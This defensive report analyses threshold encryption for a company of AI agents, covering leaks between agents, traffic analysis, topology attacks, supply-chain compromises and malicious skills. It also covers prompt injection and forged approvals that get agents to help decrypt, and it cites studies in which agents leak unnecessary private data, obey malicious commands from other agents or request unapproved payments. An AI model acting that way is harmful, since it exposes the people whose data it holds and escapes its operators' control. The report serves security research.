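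It is less clear how often ordinary work produces such combinations. Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, looked for them in 485 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. The agents, again running on Qwen3-32B, were cooperative, though some runs included attacks. For 172,949 pairs of agents in which neither appeared to have a protected value, they pooled what the two had seen and asked another language model whether the value could be recovered. The model flagged 503 pairs. Ogundoyin and Ikram checked these by hand and found no sign of the true value in 443. In the other 60, one agent had it word for word all along, so they confirmed no case of two agents working out a protected value together.

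Of these experiments, only this one pooled agents' knowledge, and it is evidence that such inferences don't always arise. It doesn't contradict Patil and colleagues, who deliberately split each secret so that the pieces would fit together. The protected values in the 485 scenarios were mostly of a kind, such as account numbers and diagnoses, that usually can't be inferred from other facts. Totals, schedules and customer records overlap much more. Ogundoyin and Ikram also tested only pairs of agents and excluded stronger collusion from their threat model.

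### Secrets that agents pass on unasked

An attacker often won't need to infer anything, because agents send each other more than they have to. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) describes a scheduling agent that returned an appointment confirmation that leaked nothing, but had included the patient's complete medical record in its message to a second agent.

One study ran 1,000 scenarios on five models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, with one agent coordinating and another doing the work. Messages between agents contained at least one unnecessary private detail in 68.8% of 4,979 runs, compared with 27.2% for the final answer to the user. Half of the scenarios involved no attack, and these leaked about as often (69.3%) as the rest, so the agents were mostly leaking details while trying to be helpful. The study did not test pooling what several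 agents knew.

The definition of a leak is strict. A typical scenario has 29 private details, of which the task requires three, and sharing any of the other 26, even with a trusted colleague, counts as a leak. The leak rate ranges from 28.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 96.2% for Mistral Large. A smaller test of four popular agent frameworks without attacks found rates of only 28–35%. El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute the difference to the attacks in the main experiment, but this can't be right, because the rate was 69.3% even in that experiment's attack-free runs. The exact percentage is probably less informative than the finding that messages between agents leaked more than final answers with every model.

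Even with threshold encryption, a document can stay encrypted in the archive while agents spread its contents through the network in their messages. Each agent that receives a detail gives an attacker another place to steal it from.

### How the arrangement of agents changes what leaks

The AgentLeak benchmark used only two agents. Ogundoyin and Ikram reran scenarios from it with up to ten agents and counted how often a protected value reached one of the added agents, none of which had permission to see it. This can't happen with two agents. It happened in 34–39% of scenarios with six agents around one coordinator, 43–48% with four to ten agents that could all talk to each other, and 50–52% with a seven-agent hierarchy. The share of scenarios with any leak stayed between 60.6% and 62.8%, so adding agents mainly changed who received the secrets.

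However, they found no simple ranking of arrangements. The rate for the larger networks was 57–66% with GPT-5-mini and 9–12% with Gemini 3.7 Flash. Changing the software framework from LangGraph to AutoGen cut the rate for the hierarchy from 49.9% to 24.7%.

*Topology Matters* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) studied a hostile agent instead. The malicious agent had up to ten rounds of conversation to try to get private details from another agent's memory, while the remaining agents cooperated in good faith. The attacker worked alone and didn't pool information with other agents. It presented its questions as part of the job, because agents openly told to steal data often refused.

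With Llama 3.1 70B and four agents, the attacker recovered 29.7% of the details when every agent could talk to every other, and 17.5% when the agents formed a tree. The distance between the attacker and its target mattered more. With six agents in a circle, the attacker recovered 29.5% from a neighbour, 15.4% from an agent two steps away and 6.1% from the agent opposite. Most leaks happened in the first few rounds. Dates and places leaked most, while identity and credit card numbers almost never did. GPT-4o leaked far less than Llama, averaging no more than about 5% in any arrangement.

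These results suggest that a coalition has a further advantage, although Liu and colleagues did not test coalitions. In a circle of six, one randomly chosen compromised agent has a 40% chance of sitting next to the agent with the secret. With two compromised agents, the chance that at least one is a neighbour rises to 70%.

Distance between agents doesn't always reduce leaks, though. In Ogundoyin and Ikram's hierarchy, AutoGen leaked a value to an added agent in 34.0% of runs when that agent was one step away, but in only 2.8% when the value had to pass through others first. LangGraph showed no such drop (55.9% and 60.3%), probably because it keeps earlier information in a shared state that later agents can read, whereas AutoGen's agents have to repeat a value in each message. A company may therefore gain nothing by spacing its agents apart if they share a memory.

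### Who asks, when and how often

Metadata is information about a message other than its content, such as its sender, recipient, length and time of sending. *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026) explains that encryption can't hide all of this, because networks need addresses, packet lengths and timing to deliver data. AES-256-GCM also leaves document sizes visible, because the ciphertext is only a few bytes longer than the plaintext. The operator of the archive server can therefore tell a two-page letter from a thousand-page contract.

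Threshold encryption creates some additional metadata. An agent with an ordinary archive key can open a document without telling anyone. Under a threshold, it has to ask other holders, who learn which document it wants, when it wants it, and the document's public label. A compromised research agent that never reads the draft agreement could still notice that the legal agent opened a file marked as acquisition material six times in one weekend.

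A higher threshold makes this leak worse, because each request goes to more holders. The table shows the chance that at least one compromised agent sees a staff member's request for a document when the system picks exactly *t* of the five agents at random.

| | 2-of-5 | 3-of-5 | 4-of-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One compromised agent | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Two compromised agents | 70% | 90% | 100% |

With a two-of-five threshold, two compromised agents could decrypt the document anyway. If the system always asks all five agents, to avoid delays when one is offline, a single compromised agent sees every request.

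An attacker may learn still more by recording encrypted traffic. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded teams of two to five cooperative agents working on ten kinds of task, including contract analysis, bug fixing and bargaining. A classifier given only the size, timing and direction of packets identified the kind of task with up to 90.7% accuracy, compared with about 10% for guessing. It could still detect the task from only one agent's traffic.

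The traffic in this test was between the agents and their language model, not between agents. The conditions also favoured the attacker, who had labelled recordings of all ten kinds of task and knew that no other kind could occur. All the agents used the same small model. The attacker's accuracy would probably be lower on a busy company network.

Traffic can also reveal which agent is at work. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) presents AgentPrint, a method for identifying agents this way. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) reports that AgentPrint has an F1 score of 0.866. F1 combines the share of a method's answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and a perfect score is 1. The same paper cites an attack on chatbots that send their replies a word or so at a time. The attack used packet sizes to work out the length of each piece, which was enough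 to reconstruct 27% of responses and infer the topic of 53%.

### Mapping the network, and drawing a false map

An attacker who knows which agents communicate can use that knowledge to choose which one to compromise next. In the five-agent company, the attacker would see that most work passes through the orchestrator. The attacker might also see which agents answer decryption requests and therefore hold shares.

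*WebWeaver* (2026) describes an attacker who controls any one agent and reconstructs the whole communication structure. The attacker asks neighbouring agents for context and looks for signs of where their information came from. The attacker avoids asking for agents' names because a simple keyword filter would catch that. If tricking agents into revealing more fails, the attacker uses a trained model to fill in the missing links.

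Another attack, CIA, works from outside the system. *Concealing LLM-Based Multi-Agent Topology via Phantom Structure Injection* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the attacker writes queries that make the system include its agents' intermediate work in the final answer. An agent's text tends to be closer in meaning to outputs it has read, so the attacker can guess which agents are linked by comparing their texts.

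Their defence, MIRAGE, shows the attacker a false structure. The agents work over the real links, while the system prepares a separate version of their output for outsiders. It designs a plausible network that differs from the real one, then adds text suggesting links that don't exist and rewords passages that would reveal the real ones. The attack's success is measured by AUC, the chance that it rates a real link above a non-existent one. With one method of designing the agent network, MIRAGE reduced the AUC to 0.64–0.68, still better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Only adding a warning to the agents' instructions left it at 0.72–0.81. MIRAGE had little effect on how well the agents did their tasks.

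Cheung, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion*, object that MIRAGE works only if the attacker never sees the real messages, which can leak in other ways. The defence they propose has agents actually send fake messages to each other, and keeps only fake links that don't noticeably change the system's answers. This reduced the F1 score of the strongest version of CIA from over 0.87 to 0.62. They could not compare the two defences directly because MIRAGE's code is not public.

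Neither defence is very effective against compromised agents working together. Five agents have ten possible links. An attacker who controls two agents can see which of the seven links involving them are in use, so a false map can protect only the other three. Illusion might still mislead a compromised agent that receives a fake message. But an attacker who controls the sender would know the message is fake, because the sender's prompt contains the instruction to write it.

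### Ways to limit inference, and their costs

The most direct remedy is to tell each agent less. The finance agent may need to know only whether the team is within its budget, not that the salaries total 410. El Yagoubi and colleagues tested a filter that removed unnecessary private details from messages and shared memory. In 120 scenarios, it reduced internal leaks from 31.5% to 2.4%, while task completion fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. Most of the failures were in tasks where the agents had a good reason to share the information.

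Several short answers can together reveal an exact number. If an agent may ask whether a total is above any figure it chooses, eight yes-or-no answers are enough to find a whole number between 0 and 255. The company therefore has to limit the number of questions as well as the detail in each answer.

Ogundoyin and Ikram propose a filter called RECONS, which looks for protected values in a message and disguises or removes any that the recipient isn't allowed to have. In scenarios held back for testing, RECONS let through 29.3% of the values that should have been hidden, about the same as a filter that removed everything it recognised (28.3%). But RECONS let through 94.1% of the permitted values, compared with 20.5% for the cruder filter, although this comparison rests on only ten scenarios in which sharing was allowed. Nearly all the remaining leaks were values that the software had failed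 to recognise, especially sensitive facts expressed in ordinary prose.

This would work well against accidental forwarding, but it would not prevent differencing. The finance agent is allowed to see 410 and the legal agent is allowed to see 330, so RECONS would pass both. To block the inference, a filter would have to store what every agent has received and compute what any group of them could deduce from it, which would make the filter an extremely valuable target.

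Adding noise deals with differencing more directly. Differential privacy, the standard method, adds a random amount to each answer so that one person's data can't change the probability of any result much. With a privacy budget of ε, one person's data can make a result at most *e*<sup>ε</sup> times as likely, or about 2.7 times if ε is 1. If salaries can be anything up to 200, a total released with ε = 1 needs noise with an average size of 200.

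For a team of five, this makes the total of 410 useless to both the attacker and the finance agent. For a company of 5,000 people with a payroll of 400,000, the same noise is an error of only 0.05%, so adding noise works well for large groups but poorly for small teams.

Budgets also add up across agents. If both agents receive a noisy total at ε = 1, the four people who appear in both have a combined budget of 2, and the limit rises from 2.7 to 7.4. To keep the combined budget at 1 even if all five agents are compromised and each has received one answer, the company would have to give each agent a budget of 0.2, with five times as much noise. RECONS includes noise with ε = 1 for numerical values, but none of the scenarios contained a suitable number, so Ogundoyin and Ikram could test it only on made-up data.

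Padding hides the exact size of documents. If the company rounds every file up to the next power of two, the files take at most twice as much space and the server learns only their rough size. To hide size completely, the company would have to pad every file to the size of the largest, so a two-page letter would take as much space as a thousand-page contract.

Cover traffic hides when agents communicate. Each agent could send every other agent one fixed-size message per minute, using a dummy when it has nothing to send. Five agents would send 28,800 messages a day, perhaps to hide 200 real ones, and twenty agents would send 547,200. The dummies take little compute because the encryption software can produce them without calling a language model, but a real message may have to wait up to a minute. The dummies don't hide the traffic to the language model that Pouryousef and colleagues analysed,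 and a compromised agent can still tell which of its own messages are real.

The company could also send dummy decryption requests, so that a compromised holder can't tell which documents matter. But the holders protect the archive partly by refusing unusual requests. If dummy requests are common and look real, the holders can no longer recognise an agent that is copying the archive.

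## Supply-chain attacks and the assumption that agents fail separately

If all five agents run the same software, an attacker can get three of the company's shares by compromising that software once. In November 2026, someone put malicious code into a package that many companies use to build AI agents, and the code could run on any machine that installed the package during the next hour.

### The agent-framework compromise

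Microsoft Agent Framework is an open-source toolkit for building AI agents and coordinating their work. Its Python package, agent-framework, has almost 200,000 downloads a month on PyPI, a public software repository. *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026) reports that an attacker uploaded malicious version 1.26.1 at 20:35 UTC on 17 November and version 1.26.2 at 21:08, and that neither was available by about 21:30. *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* (KBY Technologies, 2026) gives the end time as about 21:20, so the attack lasted 45 to 55 minutes. The second upload came after the package had already gone back to the clean version 1.26.0, so removing the first malicious version had not stopped the attacker from publishing another.

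Both versions added a small file that Python reads every time it starts, so the malicious code ran whenever any Python program started in the same environment, even one that never used Agent Framework. The framework kept working normally, which gave users no reason to suspect anything.

The code collected environment variables (settings that an operating system passes to a program) whose names contained words such as KEY, SECRET or TOKEN. It also read them from up to 300 other running programs. It copied up to 60 files that might contain passwords or keys, or up to 80 in the second version. On machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud, it requested access tokens for twelve services, including file storage and Key Vault, where companies keep encryption keys. It then sent everything in a single upload to a free website for testing web requests.

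Neither Read nor KBY Technologies could establish how the attacker got permission to publish. The framework's source repository had no release matching version 1.26.1, so the attacker probably uploaded it straight to PyPI. In May 2026, according to StepSecurity, someone with stolen publishing credentials also uploaded three malicious versions of another Microsoft package, durabletask, straight to PyPI within 35 minutes. Read has not linked the two incidents. Microsoft (2026) confirmed on 25 November that the agent-framework uploads were unauthorised, and kept the source repository offline as a precaution.

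The number of victims is also unknown. Read found that the website had stored at most 50 uploads. Some of these may have come from the same machine, since the code could run again each time Python started. The number of token requests that worked is also unclear. KBY Technologies cites the security company JFrog, which found that one kind of request was malformed and would have failed.

### What three-of-five sharing would have done

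No published account mentions threshold encryption in any of the affected systems, so the effect it would have had for the hypothetical company is inferred from how the malicious code worked.

Suppose all five agents had installed version 1.26.1. The outcome would have depended on where they kept their shares:

- If each agent had its share in an environment variable called ARCHIVE_KEY_SHARE, the code would have taken it, because the name contains KEY.
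- If the shares were in Key Vault, the code would not have found them on the machines. The attacker could still have fetched them later with a stolen token, provided that the token request worked and the agent had permission to read its share.
- If each share was on a separate machine that didn't run the package, the code could not have copied it.

In the first case, the attacker would have had five shares when three were enough to compute the archive key, 7. If the storage tokens also gave them access to the ciphertext, they could have decrypted all 10,000 documents. Splitting the key would have protected the archive no better than giving every agent a complete copy.

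The threshold scheme would not have detected the theft either. Its proofs of validity expose agents that send false partial decryptions, but a thief who copies shares doesn't need to send any. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) gives a general theorem that, in a seven-layer model of agent systems, a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another.

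If only the finance agent had installed the package, the attacker would have had one share, too few to open anything in the archive. The company would still have lost that agent's other passwords. Two infected agents would also have given the attacker too few shares to open the archive.

How many agents install a malicious version depends partly on when they update. Suppose each agent restarts once a day and installs the latest version each time. If all five restart together at a random time, the chance that they restart during a 55-minute attack is 55/1440, or 3.8%. If each restarts at its own random time, the chance that at least three restart during the attack is only 0.05%. Staggering updates takes almost no effort, but it works this well only when somebody removes the malicious version quickly.

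### Malicious skills

Agents can also load malicious instructions from a skill, which is a set of written instructions, often with scripts, for a particular kind of task. In early July 2026, an attacker copied the skills of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and published them under a similar name. The copies were still harmless when they appeared on skills.sh, a public directory, according to Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*. On 11 July the attacker added a setup guide that the skills referred to, with a command that downloaded a program, ran it and then deleted it. The program searched more than 100 places, including files with names such as secrets.json, for passwords and keys.

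Vercel and GitHub removed the skills on 2 August, within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity Labs. By then the directory showed more than 1.7 million installs. That total combines several related skills and includes repeat installs, so it doesn't measure how many people or agents the attack reached.

The same attacker also uploaded two malicious packages to PyPI. Researchers caught one in under two hours and the other within an hour. The skills lasted 22 days, perhaps because they were harder to check. The main skill files described legitimate tasks, and the command was in a second document that an agent would open only when it needed to install Paperclip. A review on the day the skills first appeared would have found nothing wrong.

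A malicious skill may reach fewer of the five agents than a malicious package. The agent-framework code ran without any agent deciding to run it, but an agent had to open and follow the Paperclip guide, at least in the main version of the attack. If only the coding agent installs software, the attacker might get only that agent's key share. But a malicious skill for something all five agents do, such as formatting reports, could reach all of them.

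An agent that follows such instructions can give away anything it can access. Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, warns that nothing separates a skill from the agent's own authority, so installing a malicious one gives the attacker complete control of the agent's identity. The attacker could then take the agent's share if the agent can read it, or at least use the agent to request documents.

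Estimates of how common malicious skills are differ widely. *MalSkills*, a detection tool, flagged 620 of about 150,000 skills, and manual review confirmed 400 of them, roughly 0.3% of the total. *MalSkills* (2026) reports that they came from all seven registries in the study, including some with their own security checks. The true number is probably higher, because the reviewers checked only the skills the tool had flagged. Unit 42 cites a much higher figure from Bitdefender, which found malicious code in about 17% of the skills it analysed during the first weeks of OpenClaw, an agent platform. The two samples are too different to combine into a single rate.

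Malicious skills usually aim to steal data. Almost 90% of the confirmed malicious skills in the *MalSkills* study did so. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) examined 157 malicious skills and found 112 instances of credential harvesting and 119 instances of instructions that manipulate an agent's behaviour, for example by telling it to suppress security warnings.

### How much a shared component adds to the risk

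Suppose again that each agent has a 5% chance of being compromised in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that an attacker gets at least three of the five is

10 × 0.05<sup>3</sup> × 0.95<sup>2</sup> + 5 × 0.05<sup>4</sup> × 0.95 + 0.05<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.12%

The three terms are the chances of losing exactly three, four and five agents. With an ordinary archive key on every agent, the comparable figure is 23%, so the split looks very effective.

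Now suppose there is also a 2% chance that an attacker compromises one component that all five agents use and gets all their shares at once. The chance of losing the archive key rises eighteenfold to 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0012, or about 2.1%, and nearly all of that risk comes from the shared component.

| Shares needed to decrypt | Chance of losing the key if agents fail independently | Chance with a 2% shared risk added |
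|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary key) | 23% | 24% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 4.2% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 2.1% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 2.0% |

The 5% and 2% figures are illustrative assumptions. Whatever the actual numbers are, raising the threshold cannot bring the total risk below the risk from the shared component. Moving from three-of-five to four-of-five would make a company's archive much harder to keep available and hardly any safer. Three-of-five is still far better than an ordinary key here because it protects well against independent attacks. To reduce the remaining 2%, the company has to change what its agents have in common.

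### Shared-failure groups

*MIRROR* (Lun, Kolte and colleagues, 2026) analyses shared components for a different purpose. Its method protects the integrity of messages between agents, so the recipient notices if anyone alters a message on the way. It is meant for agents that communicate through gateways that decrypt TLS traffic.

The sender transmits the same message over several routes, such as different gateways. To save bandwidth, some routes carry only a digest, a short fingerprint computed from the message. The recipient accepts the message only if more than half of the routes yield the same digest. An attacker who controls two of five routes can alter the message on both and compute a matching digest, but the digests from the other three routes form the majority, so the recipient rejects the altered message. The method assumes that the agents at both ends are honest. A compromised sender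 could send the same false message over every route.

Counting routes is misleading if several belong to the same provider. Lun and colleagues divide the *k* routes into shared-failure groups, where an attacker who compromises what the routes in a group have in common controls all of them. Their Proposition 1 states that the guarantee holds against an attacker who compromises a set of groups if and only if those groups contain fewer than *k*/2 routes in total. Five routes through one provider therefore offer no protection against an attack on that provider. If three providers carry two, two and one of the five routes, the recipient can tolerate an attack on any one provider.

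In experiments with five routes, no attack succeeded when the attacker controlled fewer than half of them, and every attack succeeded when the attacker controlled more than half. Lun and colleagues point out that this follows directly from their assumptions, so the tests mainly show that the software works as designed. Because all the routes used the same underlying system, the experiments did not test whether routes through different providers fail independently, which Lun and colleagues consider the most important open problem.

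A similar rule for secrecy follows from Shamir's theorem, although *MIRROR* itself doesn't cover it. Divide the *n* holders into shared-failure groups. An attacker who compromises some of these groups gets all the shares in them, so the key stays secret if and only if

total shares in the compromised groups ≤ *t* − 1

To survive an attack on any single component, a company must therefore keep every shared-failure group below *t* shares. To also survive the separate compromise of *c* other agents, it must limit the largest group to *t* − 1 − *c* shares.

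A compromised group can also refuse to decrypt. The other holders can still decrypt only if there are at least *t* of them, so no group should have more than *n* − *t* members. Under three-of-five, both limits are two, and the company needs at least three groups. Under two-of-five or four-of-five, one of the limits drops to a single member, so every agent would need its own group.

Suppose the agents have the same two-two-one split, with the orchestrator and research agent on framework A, the finance and legal agents on framework B, and the coding agent on framework C. Poisoning framework A or B gives an attacker two shares, and poisoning C gives one, so none of these attacks alone is enough to decrypt the archive.

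The threshold scheme fails if an attacker compromises two of the three frameworks. A and B together give the attacker four shares, and either of them with C gives three, which is enough to compute the key. The company's three-of-five threshold for agents is therefore effectively a two-of-three threshold for frameworks. An attacker can also get three shares by poisoning A or B and then breaking into any one agent that runs on another framework.

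### How to divide five agents

Using more frameworks helps only if the company divides its agents among them correctly. In the table, each agent still has a 5% chance of being compromised in a year, and each framework has a separate 2% chance.

| Frameworks and the agents on each | Chance that an attacker compromises at least one framework | Chance that an attacker gets three or more shares |
|---|---|---|
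| One framework: 5 | 2.0% | 2.1% |
| Three frameworks: 3, 1, 1 | 5.9% | 2.2% |
| Three frameworks: 2, 2, 1 | 5.9% | 0.8% |
| Five frameworks: 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 9.6% | 0.3% |

Putting three agents on one framework and one on each of two others is slightly worse than using a single framework, because the group of three still has enough shares to open the archive and attackers have two more frameworks to target. Moving one agent from that group to one of the other two frameworks cuts the risk by almost two-thirds. Using five frameworks reduces the risk further, but the company would face almost a 10% chance each year that one of them is compromised. Each incident might expose an agent's passwords and the documents it has read, even if the archive key stays safe.

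Frameworks are only one of the things that agents share. The company would have to check the other common components in the same way.

| Shared component | What an attacker who controls it could do | How the company could divide it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent framework | Run code on each agent's machine and copy the share | Use different frameworks, or keep shares on separate machines |
| Language model | Influence which decryption requests the agents answer | Use models from different developers |
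| Cloud account | Copy disks or read keys from the cloud's key store | Use accounts with different providers |
| Update channel | Send malicious versions of any package to all agents | Pin versions and stagger updates |
| Administrator's account | Log in to every machine | Give each administrator access to fewer than *t* holders |
| Threshold library | Leak the shares or make the key predictable | Use independently written libraries |

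One malicious prompt that manipulates several agents can have a similar effect without touching any of these components.

If the company spreads its five agents over three frameworks but runs them all in one cloud account, the frameworks form groups of two, two and one, but the account forms a group of five, and whoever controls it could get all the shares. Groups can also overlap. If the orchestrator shares a framework with the research agent and a cloud provider with the finance agent, an attacker who compromises both that framework and that provider gets three shares, even though each group has only two agents.

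The threshold library is easy to overlook because the company installs it for protection. The five agents generated their key by adding random numbers that each had picked. If they had all used a tampered library that picked numbers the attacker could predict, the attacker could have calculated the key without stealing any shares.

### Does diversity work?

The agent-framework incident is some evidence that it can. Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft Agent Framework* (2026) reports, citing Microsoft, that the attack affected only one Python package. The framework's other Python packages and its version for .NET, another programming platform, were clean. A company with two agents on the affected package and three on .NET would have lost at most two shares to this attack, even though both versions came from Microsoft.

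Other attacks work across different products. Kurmi (2026) describes one from June 2026 in which an attacker used a contributor's compromised account to add files to a Microsoft code repository. The files ran a credential-stealing program when a developer opened the repository in Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor or VS Code. These tools come from four companies, so using a mix of them would not have protected a team from this attack.

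Separately written programs can also have the same accidental flaws. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program from the same specification, and ran each version on a million test inputs. The programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But on 1,255 inputs at least two versions failed together, about ten times as often as expected if they failed independently. Some inputs were harder to handle correctly, and different programmers made mistakes on the same ones.

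That experiment studied accidental mistakes, so it applies more to attacks that exploit existing bugs than to attacks that insert malicious code. An attacker who finds a flaw in one framework may find the same flaw in its competitors. But stealing the password of one framework's maintainer doesn't give the attacker access to another framework, however similar the code is. Running agents on different frameworks should therefore protect better against malicious updates than against shared bugs.

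Software diversity can be worthwhile even for bugs. In *OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance* (2011), Garcia, Bessani and colleagues compared about 15 years of reported vulnerabilities in 11 operating systems and found that several combinations had few in common. Some pairs of systems are much more closely related than others, so a company would have to choose its combination carefully.

Language models seem less promising as a source of diversity. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes, even when different companies had developed them. The study measured ordinary errors, not how often the same attack would work on two models, but its results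 make it risky to assume that models from different developers will fail separately.

### Hidden dependencies and cost

A company can only divide its agents into groups that fail separately if it knows what the agents share. Lun and colleagues warn that two providers may resell the same infrastructure, in which case two groups that look separate would really be one. Different packages and skills can also depend on the same underlying software.

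*Skills Are Not Islands* (Jia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traced the dependencies of 1.43 million skills and found that reuse was concentrated on a small number of skills and packages. About 73% of the PyPI packages came in through other skills and did not appear in a skill's own declarations. Between 60% and 78% of the skill dependencies with security warning signs were also indirect, so someone who read only the main skill would have missed them. Almost 59% of the skills share a name with another skill, so names are not a reliable guide either. Two agents with different skills could easily rely on the same package without their developers knowing.

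A hidden dependency shared by several frameworks can undo most of the benefit of using them. With the two-two-one split, the chance of losing three or more shares was 0.8%. If all three frameworks turn out to rely on the same package, and it has a 1% chance of being compromised, the chance of losing that many shares rises to about 1.8%, close to the 2.1% for a single framework.

Diversity also takes money and attention, because the company has to review updates and maintain expertise for three frameworks. If a small company does this less carefully and the yearly risk for each framework doubles to 4%, the two-two-one arrangement has a 1.7% chance of losing the archive key, so the company would gain very little from paying for two extra frameworks.

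A cheaper approach is to run all five agents on one framework but move each share, the part that matters most for the archive, to a small program on its own machine. This program would only check requests and compute partial decryptions. It wouldn't need an agent framework, a language model or any skills, so it would have far fewer dependencies to review. The November attack would not have reached shares held this way. An attacker who took over the agents could still request documents through them, so the programs would have to be able to refuse unusual requests without relying on the agents' judgement.

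These five programs could still all be compromised at once if they ran the same code. But because they need few updates, the company could install each new version on two machines first and wait before updating the others. If the version is found to be malicious during the wait, the attacker has at most two shares, and the company can replace all the shares before continuing. A wait of one day would have been long enough to catch the agent-framework attack, but catching the Paperclip skills would have taken more than three weeks.

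## When agents can be manipulated into helping to decrypt

Keeping the shares on separate machines protects them from theft, but something still has to decide which decryption requests to answer. If a language model makes that decision, an attacker can try to persuade it. An agent manipulated this way keeps its share secret and computes its partial decryptions correctly, but sends them to someone who should not have them.

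Suppose an attacker has copied the draft agreement's ciphertext, (8, 16), from the archive server but has no shares. They pose as an auditor and ask the research, finance and legal agents to help decrypt it. If all three agree, the attacker receives 18, 4 and 16, combines them as any recipient would, and gets the mask, 12, and the document's key, 9. An attacker who already controls the finance agent needs to persuade only two others.

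Unlike a thief with three shares, the attacker doesn't learn the archive key. They have to ask again for each document, and the holders can stop answering at any time. But if the attacker wants only the draft agreement, persuading three holders works as well as stealing three shares.

The cryptographic checks don't stop an attacker from manipulating agents into helping to decrypt. The ciphertext is genuine, so it passes the test that blocks chosen-ciphertext attacks, and every partial decryption has a valid proof. Methods for filtering out faulty agents don't help either. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026), agents score one another's answers to maths and common-sense questions and discard the worst, but a partial decryption sent to an attacker is still correct, so scoring wouldn't filter it out. The secrecy theorem still holds, but any holder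 that answers the attacker counts towards *t*.

### How easily agents give in

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to manipulate 13 models with instructions hidden in emails, files and web pages. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent took a particular harmful action and its reply to the user gave no sign of it. Some attempts succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

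Even the lowest rate is a problem if the attacker can keep trying. If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 0.5% success rate would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 140 attempts. At 8.5%, it would take about eight. The competitors could see the agent's whole conversation, which most real attackers can't, and newer models may resist better. The review *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that existing defences reduce the risk but don't solve the problem.

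Requests from other agents may be more persuasive. In one test in *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025), every model carried out a malicious command when another agent asked it to. Those models are now old, but the result is a concern for the company because its holders receive nearly all their requests from other agents.

The threshold also helps the attacker persuade each holder, because they can truthfully say that its partial decryption reveals nothing by itself. *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026) describes a similar attack on a professor's calendar. Several students' agents each asked whether the professor was free on one weekday, and the attacker combined the answers to get the professor's availability for the whole week. Each request looked harmless, and no agent saw the others' conversations.

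An attacker can also plant false evidence. If the holders check the company's records for a lawyer's approval before they help to open the draft agreement, the attacker could add a forged approval to those records. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (Wang and Mannby, 2026) tested how well agents detect forged records by mixing some into a set of genuine files and asking the agents factual questions. The forgeries had two flaws that a careful reader could spot: a date earlier than that of the record they supposedly corrected, and a missing catalogue line.

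With five forged files in the set, Claude Opus 5 gave the forged answer once in 180 trials when it read the files itself, and in 75 when it relied on a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to read them. However, a simple correction notice fooled GPT-5.6 Sol in 172 of 180 trials, even when the model read the files itself. Without its two flaws, the notice fooled both Sol and Opus 5 almost every time. Explicit instructions to the reader failed in every test. A fake approval may therefore work better than an order to decrypt. Careful reading is not enough to protect the holders, so they need a signature they can verify.

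### Why identical holders may give in together

If all five holders use the same model with the same instructions, a message that persuades one will probably persuade the others. The attacker can rent the same model and test messages privately until one works, so the company's holders may see only that message.

Suppose each holder would agree to 10% of an attacker's messages. If their decisions were independent, a message sent to all five would persuade at least three of them about 0.9% of the time. If they always decided alike, it would persuade all five 10% of the time. Raising the threshold from three to four would cut the attacker's success rate to 0.05% if decisions were independent, but leave it at 10% if they were identical. Real holders would probably fall between these cases, since their conversations differ and models don't always give the same answer to the same input.

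Two papers provide some evidence of such correlated failures. In *PlanFlip* (2026), a single injected instruction corrupted an agent's plan and also biased the agent checking it, which ran on the same model. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that having several models vote on a judgement protects much less against injected instructions if all the models come from one family. These tests did not involve decryption, but they suggest that holders running the same model can fail together even when their machines and software are separate.

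Using different models should reduce this risk but not eliminate it. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked on several model families and in 21 of their 41 scenarios. Competitors could adapt a successful attack from one model to another, so the results may overstate how well attacks transfer, but a real attacker could do the same.

### The October 2026 study of authorisation

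*Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies whether agents request actions without proper approval, and whether those requests succeed. In a typical task, an agent receives a message saying that a $100 expense claim has been approved. It can request the payment, take a safe step such as asking for confirmation, or do nothing. The agent cannot see the official record, which supports the message in one version of the task and contradicts it in the other. Before paying, the payment tool checks that enough approvers have signed.

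The main experiments used 66,090 calls to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Nemotron 3 Super 120B and Llama 4 Maverick. Two later experiments added 1,800 and 960 calls. Some models failed checks set in advance, so not every experiment covers all four models.

One experiment gave agents false claims with invalid approvals. Llama requested the action in 54.2% of trials, Nemotron in 52.1%, GPT-5.4 in 0.8% and Claude in none. The tool carried out none of these requests because its rule rejects every invalid approval, whatever the model does.

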